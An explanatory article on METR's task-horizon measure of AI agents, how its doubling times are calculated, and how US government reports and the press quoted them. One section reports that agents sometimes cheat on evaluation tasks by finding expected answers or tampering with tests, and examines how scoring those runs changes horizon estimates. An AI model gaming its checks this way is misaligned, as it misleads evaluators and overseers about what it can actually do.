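# Task-Horizon Doubling Times in Official Statements and Policy Debate

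## What a task horizon is and how its doubling time is calculated

A task horizon measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, without a human directing each step. An agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person one hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 as the "time horizon". It reported that the horizon of the best agents had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Governments, legislators and officials have since repeated that doubling time, and later, shorter estimates, to say how fast AI is advancing.

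METR was founded in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit to test leading models as outsiders. According to a New York Times column that The Indian Express reprinted in 2026, METR has about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, and the big AI companies give it computing credits but no cash.

### What benchmark scores left unclear

A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of test problems. By early 2025, leading models were beating experts on most exam-style problems. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the plain-language announcement of the new measure, pointed out that no agent could reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Readers could therefore infer very little from a 90% exam score about what a model could do in an office.

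Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe three problems with AI benchmarks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Benchmark problems are often artificial. Designers often choose problems because current models fail at them, which skews any comparison with people. Models also now reach top scores on each new benchmark so quickly that no single test can place GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) on the same scale.

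The time a person needs to complete a task offered such a scale, since it can be measured for both a three-second task and an eight-hour one. There was also reason to expect length to matter, because agents seemed to fail more from trouble stringing many actions together than from missing knowledge, and longer tasks need more actions. The researcher Richard Ngo had already proposed in 2023 to rank AI systems by how long a human expert would need to match them, and METR contributed the data.

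### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR calculates horizons from a fixed set of test tasks called its task suite. The original suite has 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven hard problems in machine-learning research engineering, each of which METR counts as eight hours long. METR wrote the other 66, which are single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds. It needed these short tasks to extend the chart back to 2019, because GPT-3 scored zero on everything in HCAST and RE-Bench.

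One of the shortest tasks is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which people answer in three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics chip, with the goal of a thirtyfold speed-up. METR's January revision of the suite has since raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a further round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

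METR measured how long the tasks take humans by timing paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks they had no human time, so researchers estimated the length.

The time METR assigns to a task, called its human baseline, is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts, which keeps one slow worker from dominating the result. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, while an ordinary average would be 75. METR leaves out failed attempts because, it says, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. This is a judgement call that affects the level of the results. An analyst who posts on the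 forum LessWrong as ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and got horizons 28 to 47% longer.

The people METR timed were new to each task. In a side experiment, METR gave its contractors a few real issues from its own code repository, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. Adding simple comments across ten files took the maintainers under five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. The agents failed that task in all 30 runs. An "hour" on METR's scale is therefore an hour of work for a capable newcomer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its current figures, suggests that readers picture a new hire or freelancer who has the skills but has never seen the project.

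A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR has in mind something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

### From test runs to a success curve

METR then gives the same tasks to the AI models. Software called a scaffold lets each model run commands and act on the results. For the 2025 paper, each model attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

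Success falls as tasks get longer. The best models of March 2025 passed almost every task that takes people under four minutes, and fewer than one in ten of those beyond about four hours. METR summarises this decline, separately for each model, with an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task.
- t is the length of the task, in human time.
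- h is the model's 50% horizon, in the same unit as t.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, which counts doublings. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times t must double to reach h, and it is negative if the task is longer than the horizon.
- β is the slope. With a large β the model goes abruptly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks lengthen, and with a small β the decline is gentle.
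- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At x = 0 it gives one half.

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t equals h, the difference is zero and p is 50%. That is all "50% horizon" means. METR knows t for every task and has the record of passes and fails, so only h and β are missing. A computer searches for the pair of values under which the observed record is most probable. Many tasks come in families of near-duplicates, and METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n so that large families do not swamp the rest. (METR's own formula has a plain "log". The base of the logarithm changes only the scale on which β comes out.)

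For an invented model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the bracketed term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, which gives σ(−1.2), or about 0.23.

| Human time for the task | Doublings below the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 65% |
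| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −2 | 23% |

The model's success rate declines gradually through the one-hour mark, from about three quarters on 15-minute tasks to nearly a quarter on four-hour tasks. A stricter standard is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, which for this model is a task length of about 12 minutes.

The percentages are averages over many tasks, and success rates vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent, and other features of the task also affect whether the agent succeeds.

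The method borrows from the statistics of school and psychological testing, where a similar curve links a pupil's ability to the difficulty of a question. Test designers usually infer difficulty from how many people get the question wrong. METR instead uses the time a human takes to complete the task, so h is measured in minutes rather than abstract points, and one model's horizon does not depend on how other models performed.

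Because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, a model's horizon can fall when its results improve. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours but occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes and refitted the curve, the horizon fell to nine hours. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. Opus 4.6 was an extreme case because its horizon lay near the top of the suite's range, where METR has few tasks to constrain the curve.

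### From horizons to a doubling time

Each model now has one number, its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues plotted these numbers for the leading models against the dates on which the developers announced them, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T)

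Here t is calendar time, no longer the length of a task. H₀ is the horizon at the start, H(t) is the horizon after time t, and T is the doubling time. When t = T, the exponent is 1, so the horizon has doubled, and by t = 2T it has quadrupled. If the line has a slope of b doublings a month, T is 1/b months.

A task horizon that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 8 for four months. Over two years, the factors are about 11 and 64. Officials who replace "seven months" with "four months" are therefore claiming much faster growth than the small change in wording suggests.

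In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the abstract and 59 minutes according to the body text. The doubling time was 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. In a later version, which added OpenAI's o3 with a horizon of about 110 minutes, the estimated doubling time was 207 days.

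Readers can roughly check the doubling time by hand. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's task horizon at two seconds. An increase from two seconds to 50 minutes is a factor of 1,500, or about ten and a half doublings, and roughly six years separate GPT-2 from the model with the 50-minute horizon. Dividing 72 months by ten and a half gives a doubling time of just under seven months.

The paper also said that growth might have sped up in 2024. The most recent models lay above the long-run line, and a line fitted to the 2024 and 2025 models alone was steeper. The paper expressed little confidence in the steeper line because it was based on only six or seven leading models. It added that a speed-up might not last, because developers had begun to train models specifically to act in long sequences of steps, and the early gains from such training could be the easy ones.

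The seven-month doubling time deserves more trust than any single horizon. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval running from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a January note for METR (2026) on the measure's limits, one of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote of having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. But errors of this kind tend to affect all models together. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend line, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. Carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one worker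 and another would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The slope could also be wrong if the people timed on the harder tasks tended to be stronger, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data from METR.

The interval of 171 to 249 days accounts for random variation in tasks and attempts, but not for the choice to test software work or to time contractors instead of maintainers. METR's announcement allowed for such choices by giving a wider range, which never became well known. METR was "fairly confident" only of one to four doublings a year, or a doubling time of three to twelve months.

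### What the hours refer to

A task horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, expressed as the time the task takes a human. People often mistake it for the length of time an AI can keep working, which METR corrects in the first answer of the FAQ on its web page. When an agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, because it takes fewer steps, looks up less and writes code more quickly.

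An AI agent's running time can differ widely from its task horizon. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from an organisation that gives career advice, recalls a statement by the AI company Anthropic in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours on building an app. METR's central estimate of the task horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same season was under five hours. The figures do not conflict, because the first is how long the machine ran and the second is how long a skilled person would need for a task the model has an even chance of completing. An agent could spend 30 hours or ten minutes on a task that a person would finish in an afternoon.

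Even careful writers easily make this mistake. The New York Times column said that users of agents really wanted to know "how long they could work before getting stuck". A few lines later, it described METR's procedure more or less correctly, but that procedure measures something else. METR's term may be partly responsible for the confusion, since "time horizon" sounds like the length of time an agent can keep running.

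A model's task horizon is the task length at which it has even odds of success, so it can complete some longer tasks and fail some shorter ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, has a horizon of under an hour but completed some tasks that take people more than four hours. The horizon is therefore not the longest task a model can manage, although *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI republishes the figures, introduces it that way before setting out the fitted curve.

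### Why the chart reached people outside the field

METR's task-horizon chart is unusually well known for a technical measurement. The column in The Indian Express quotes Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, as saying that METR's evaluations "escaped containment" from Silicon Valley, and the columnist thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the world's stock market. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the chart badly misleads people about real work, but he still counts it among the clearest ways anyone had found to show that AI was growing exponentially.

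Much of this comes from the unit, because everyone knows what an hour of work is. Most other measures of AI progress are percentages on tests that outsiders have never seen, or index points with no meaning outside the index. A minister or a company director can hear that AI has gone from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of an hour and feel no need to ask what the test was.

The graph is also easy to extend, because a logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height and so shows exponential growth as a straight line. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the columnist that the group had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line".

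The regular doubling also reminds people of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and the pattern held for decades. The comparison makes METR's trend seem more reliable than its short record justifies. Both trends began as patterns observed in data, with no theory to guarantee that they would continue. But an engineer can count the components on a chip, while a task horizon depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it hired to time them and what shape of curve it fitted.

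The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus had made a similar complaint in *The latest AI scaling graph*, soon after the paper appeared. He noted that Kwa and colleagues had written about software tasks, but people sharing their chart on social media wrote about tasks in general.

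## Why the doubling time has been given as seven, four and three months

An official can accurately cite METR for a doubling time of seven, four or three months in the task horizon of the best AI agents. METR published all three rates in one post in January 2026, when it introduced TH1.1, the revised version of its task suite. The doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR rounds the 196 days to seven months, though six and a half would be closer.

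Journalists use these rates without saying which one they have chosen. Coast FM reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That rate is fair for the period since 2019, but it describes the length of tasks AI can complete, not how good AI is. Newsroom America wrote in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026) that METR's original plot had shown a doubling every four months. That plot, from March 2025, showed a doubling every seven months. The four-month rate is for models since 2023 on the revised suite.

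| Published | Task suite | Models in the fit | Success rate | Doubling time (confidence interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 212 days (171–249) | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | TH1 | since 2019 | 50% | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | since 2019 | 50% | 196 days (none given) | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | TH1 | since 2023 | 50% | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6× |
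| January 2026 | TH1.1 | since 2023 | 50% | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| January 2026 | TH1 | since 2024 | 50% | 109 days (none given) | 10× |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | since 2024 | 50% | 89 days (none given) | 17× |
| November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 together | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | 3.6 months (second-hand) | 10× |

All the confirmed rows use the 50% success rate of METR's original paper, yet yearly growth ranges from 3.6× to 17× within the January post alone. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach 13 hours (a long working day) at the lower rate and about 300 hours (nearly two months of full-time work) at the higher rate.

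### The years in the fit

The horizons of the leading models curve upwards from METR's straight trend line, so a later starting year gives a steeper line and a shorter doubling time.

Three values from TH1.1 show the doubling time getting shorter. The horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It doubled about 4.1 times in the 23 months between the first two models, or once every five and a half months, and 2.4 times in the next nine months, or once every just under four months.

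In August 2025, the outside AI researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. He concluded that AI had advanced somewhat faster than before, but without a very large jump. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought eight-hour horizons by that August.

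METR's fit for models since 2024, on the same original suite, gives 109 days, which is shorter than either of his yearly figures. It includes models released up to November 2025, three months after he wrote. Because there are so few releases in the window, the result depends heavily on which models come first and last.

A long window contains more models and leaves less room for choosing a convenient start date. But if growth sped up in 2024, an average since 2019 combines the old rate with the new one and is accurate for neither period. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth did speed up, with acceleration on three measures of AI capability, though not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark for which it had little early data. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models directly on the problems.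 Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

"Every seven months" is therefore a fair summary of the whole record, but probably too slow for software tasks in the past two years. The 89-day rate reflects more recent progress but is based on few models. METR's TH1.1 trend includes only 11 models that led the field when they came out, and the fit since 2024 uses fewer.

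### The tasks in the suite

In January METR also added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. METR also replaced its in-house testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government body that tests advanced models and has its own estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks.

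The new suite gave shorter doubling times for the same years. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20% more rapid progress, but 20% is roughly how much shorter the doubling time became. Doublings per year rose by 26%, and growth over a year rose from 4.6× to 6.9×.

The trend line became steeper because estimates for older models fell while those for newer models rose. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall but accepts that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity.

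The change of software from Vivaria to Inspect had less effect than the change of tasks. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old tasks in Vivaria, 270 minutes with the old tasks in Inspect, and 320 minutes with the new tasks in Inspect. Two of the five models that METR compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that figure is only partly based on TH1.1. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, none of them from before 2023. Some models were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. METR therefore combined its old estimates for those three with the new estimates for later models. The resulting trend line fit the data slightly less closely than before.

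METR pointed out that the new doubling time of 131 days lies inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But it is only two days above the lower bound, and the old doubling time of 165 days lies outside the new interval of 107 to 161. The intervals also describe how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, some of them revised, so their results should agree more closely than those of two unrelated suites. The doubling time is evidently quite sensitive to which tasks METR includes.

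The choice of start year still affects the doubling time more than the choice of task suite. On the original tasks, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by a factor of 1.8. Switching to the TH1.1 suite then shortens it by another factor of 1.2.

### Noise at the top of the scale

Short trend lines depend most on the newest models, whose horizons METR can measure least well. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The original suite had measured times for six of its 14 tasks of that length.

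Adding more long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate with the original suite to 2.3 times with TH1.1. But METR calculates its intervals as if the human time for each task were known exactly. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times, the intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.

To find the point at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The success curve from the 2025 paper can be rearranged to show why:

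h = t · 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

Suppose the hardest part of a suite consists of ten 16-hour tasks, and the slope β is 0.6. A model that passes six of them has a 50% horizon of about 26 hours. With seven passes the horizon is about 43 hours, and with eight it is about 79. The seventh pass therefore adds 17 hours and the eighth adds 36, and all three horizons are longer than any task in the suite. If the model passes all ten, those tasks set no upper limit on its horizon.

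Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came close to this situation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The interval spans about 3.6 doublings, which is 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate and nearly 11 months at the 89-day rate.

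In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) observed that 12 hours was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. At face value, the horizon had doubled in two months. Lee thought it was impossible to tell whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident. He quoted David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

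For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", but commentators soon dropped the "at least". The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the model as completing some tasks of "roughly 16 hours", and Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, wrote that the graph was "up to sixteen hours now". Having only a lower bound also makes the trend harder to estimate. If the true value is 40 hours, entering 16 as an ordinary measurement makes the fitted line too flat, while leaving Mythos out omits the most recent progress.

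Marcus also objected to the claim that Mythos had "broken" the graph. He argued that METR had run out of hard enough tasks only at the 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He has a point, because horizons are shorter at higher success rates, and METR has more tasks and better data on human completion times at those lengths. An 80% horizon can therefore still distinguish between models whose 50% horizons are too long for the suite to measure.

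### Modelling choices and the March 2026 correction

Analysts can fit different curves to the same test results. METR uses regularization, a standard technique that penalises extreme values in a fit so that a few unusual results cannot produce an implausible curve. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in how it had applied the technique. METR says the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

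A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or four to six weeks of growth at the faster January rates. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are about six and a half doublings apart on TH1.1, so cutting only Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, or roughly a week on the 131-day figure. The doubling times in METR's January post predate the correction, so they are probably a little too short.

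METR expects analysis choices to matter more as models pass nearly every task in the suite. But the choices that ErnestScribbler varied barely changed the doubling time, so such choices cannot explain the difference between seven months and four.

### Runs in which the agent cheated

An agent cheats when it passes the scoring program without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or tampering with the test. Evaluators can count such a run as a failure or a success, or leave it out. METR's estimate of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

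Counting cheated runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at one doubling every 89 days. The choice of scoring rule for one model therefore matters more than the whole March correction. The two larger values are also far beyond the longest tasks in METR's original suite, which took people about 30 hours, so they depend on extending the curve into a range where METR had few or no tasks.

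Each rule has a drawback. If a cheated run counts as a success, the horizon partly measures how easy the scoring program is to fool. Leaving the run out assumes that the agent would have done as well on that task as on similar ones where it worked honestly, though it may have cheated because the task was too hard. An employer who wanted the work done would naturally count the run as a failure, but this can understate what the agent can do, since some agents take a shortcut on tasks they could have solved. The lowest figure is the safest to quote for a claim about useful work, but it could be too low for a claim about the most a model might be capable of.

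### What TH2 changed

METR needed longer tasks because its existing ones could no longer measure the strongest models. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with such tasks, known as TH2. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some of the new tasks are also more open-ended, and models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

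Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons. A model that passes nearly everything in TH1.1 may fail some tasks that would take a person much longer, and those failures would again let METR put an upper limit on its estimate of the model's horizon.

But timing three people on a single 100-hour task would take 300 hours, nearly an eighth of all the human working time behind the 2025 paper. METR therefore has a strong reason to estimate rather than measure the human times for its longest tasks, as it already did for most of the long tasks in TH1.1. Adding more hard tasks can then narrow the confidence interval while the human times behind it become less certain. Open-ended work is also hard to score, because a program cannot always check whether an agent has succeeded.

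The headline doubling time reported from the update, for TH1.1 and TH2 tasks together, is 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand and needs to be checked against METR's post before it is quoted, along with the years and success rate it refers to. It equals about 110 days, which is between the January rates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Even if it is correct, it would not show that progress had slowed or sped up, because METR changed the tasks between the two calculations.

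### What a checkable citation states

A reader can check a doubling time if the citation gives the task suite, the date of publication, the release years of the models in the fit, the success rate and the confidence interval. All of this fits in one sentence: "In January 2026 METR estimated, on its TH1.1 suite, that the 50% task horizon of leading models released since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days."

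The date matters because METR revises its results. Its web page of current figures keeps TH1 and TH1.1 as separate series and adds new models from time to time, so someone who follows a link months later may find a different number from the one an official quoted. The interval matters because it shows how uncertain the estimate is. METR's January table gives no interval for the 89-day rate, and a careful citation would mention that.

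A citation of a single model's horizon needs the same details, with the model's name in place of the range of years. If METR gave only a lower bound, the citation has to keep the words "at least". If the agent cheated, it also has to state how METR scored those runs, because GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is either a day and a half of human work or more than six weeks, depending on the scoring.

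## How government and intergovernmental reports cited the figure

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, quoted METR's doubling time in its January 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The Council compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and considers whether AI could divide countries in the same way. In section 3.3.1, it writes that the length of tasks AI can complete has been "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years".

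That sentence omits that METR's trend is for tasks at which an agent succeeds half the time, and that those tasks are mostly software work. The Council includes both conditions in the title of its Figure 4 on the next page, but the sentence doesn't refer to the figure. Anyone who quotes the sentence alone presents a finding about software tests as one about work in general.

### What the Council used the figure for

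Among economic effects, the Council gives the most weight to growth in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. This growth comes late because firms have to adopt a technology and reorganise around it. The Council points out that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology investments in the 1970s and 1980s. Economists who wait for productivity statistics might therefore not notice AI's effect until many years after it began.

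The Council therefore follows leading indicators, which it sorts into investment, performance and adoption. METR's figure is in the performance group, under the heading "Improving benchmark scores". This placement is odd, since METR devised the measure partly because benchmark scores revealed so little about useful work.

The Council gives its indicators in different units, but most can be converted to doubling times. The computing power used to train a model grows about fourfold a year, so it doubles every six months. Task length doubles every seven months, and the revenue of the top AI companies, which triples each year, doubles every seven and a half months. Adoption has grown more slowly. The share of businesses that pay for AI rose from 7% to 45% in three years, doubling roughly every 13 months. The share of firms that use AI to produce goods or services rose from just under 4% to about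 10% in two years, doubling roughly every 18 months.

These comparisons are rough, because a percentage cannot keep doubling past 100. But the indicators closest to economic use are growing the slowest, and the seven-month doubling time is closer to that of the industry's spending on computing than to the pace at which firms are changing how they work. The Council writes in its introduction that "many of these metrics are doubling every few months", which describes computing spending better than it describes the changes at firms.

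The Council does not use METR's doubling time in any of its calculations. Its estimates of AI's effect on gross domestic product, which range from about 1% to more than 45%, come from separate studies by economists and companies.

The Council takes a more general impression of speed from the figure. It concludes that AI is getting better at handling "larger and larger projects on its own", and that future AI will probably be very different from today's. The phrase "on its own" goes further than the measurement supports, because an agent that fails half of the tasks at its horizon still needs someone to check which ones it failed.

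The Council warned that scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve with more computing power and data, are "not laws of nature" and could someday end. It attached no such warning to METR's doubling time, which is the same kind of observed regularity.

### The Council's wording beside METR's

All three of the passage's footnotes cite METR's March 2025 announcement, and the passage closely follows METR's phrasing.

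| Point | METR, March 2025 | Council of Economic Advisers, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does well | "vastly better than humans at text prediction and knowledge tasks" | "vastly better than humans at many exams and tasks" |
| Why length matters | Agents "struggle with stringing together longer sequences of actions" | The same words |
| Larger projects | Agents cannot "carry out substantive projects by themselves" | The same words |
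| Remote executive assistance | Agents are "unable to reliably handle" it | Agents are "unable to fully substitute" for it |
| Real-world impact of AI progress | Capabilities are growing fast, but it is "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact" | Absent |
| Doubling time | "around 7 months", with the 50% success rate in the body of the text | "every 7 months", with the 50% success rate only in the chart's title |
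| Range | One to four doublings a year | Absent |
| Recent growth | A steeper trend in 2024 and 2025 | Absent |
| Forecast | Week-long tasks within two to four years, if the trend continues | Absent |

The Council deserves some credit for keeping METR's warning about what agents could not do, since it had little reason to include it in a report promoting American leadership in AI. But it softened the warning slightly. An agent that does 95% of an assistant's work well and botches the rest might count as fairly reliable, but it could not fully substitute for the assistant, so the Council's version would remain true of much better agents than METR was describing. METR had also written that agents could not "directly substitute for human labor", so the Council may simply have merged two of METR's sentences.

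The warning was also ten months old. METR wrote it in March 2025, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The Council repeated it in January 2026, with the word "currently", beside a chart that ends with Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. The warning was probably still right about substantial projects, but it was too old to be evidence of what the best agents were unable to do by then.

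METR is partly responsible for the missing success rate. The summary at the top of its announcement gives the doubling time without a success rate and mentions software only in the next sentence, which is about forecasts. The technical paper's abstract is harder to misquote because Kwa and colleagues name the 50% horizon just before the doubling time, and in the sentence that gives the doubling time they add that the trend may have accelerated since 2024.

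Lack of space does not explain the omission either, because the Council's sentence has 23 words and a version with both conditions needs only 20: "Since 2019, the length of software tasks that AI agents complete with 50% success has doubled about every seven months."

The Council's chart shows faster recent growth than the seven-month doubling time in its text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the best model nine months later would have reached about two hours and 24 minutes. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out that November, was four hours and 49 minutes, twice as long. METR had warned in its announcement that fitting the trend to data from 2024 and 2025 alone would bring the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years.

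Readers could not easily see this in the chart, because the Council plotted hours on a linear scale from zero to six. Any steady doubling curves sharply upward on a linear scale, so doubling every seven months looks much like doubling every four. On METR's logarithmic chart, the newer models rise above the straight trend line. The Council's scale was also too short to show the uncertainty about Opus 4.5, since METR's interval extended beyond 20 hours.

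The Council labels the vertical axis as task length for a human engineer, but METR timed people who were new to each task, and they probably took longer than an engineer who knew the project would have.

By leaving out the steeper recent trend and METR's forecasts, the Council made progress look slower than METR thought it might be. The Council had said in its introduction that it would concentrate on data "that can be seen and measured today", which may be why it omitted the forecasts. It also left out the success rate and the range, which made the finding look more certain than it is.

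The Council's most important omission, for a report on economic growth, is METR's remark that AI capabilities were clearly growing fast but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact. METR was writing about AI progress in general, and it presented task length as a measure that does matter for real-world impact. The Council covers some of the uncertainty elsewhere by giving a very wide range of GDP estimates and describing mixed evidence on jobs. But it never says that the link between longer tasks and economic output, which is its reason for including the figure, is uncertain.

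### From the report to the press

The Council used the passage again in April 2026, in the Economic Report of the President, which the White House sends to Congress each year. Its fifth chapter, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeats the January text almost word for word, but the sentence about doubling now refers readers to the chart, which gives the success rate and the type of task.

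The chapter still gives a doubling time of seven months "for the past 6 years", a phrase that dates from METR's March 2025 announcement. By April 2026 the record covered about seven years and METR had published shorter doubling times for recent models, but "7 months" remained defensible as a long-run average.

The chart was more out of date. It ends with Opus 4.5, although Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, twice as high as the chart goes. The latest unemployment rate in the chapter is for December 2025, which suggests that the Council had finished most of the text long before publication.

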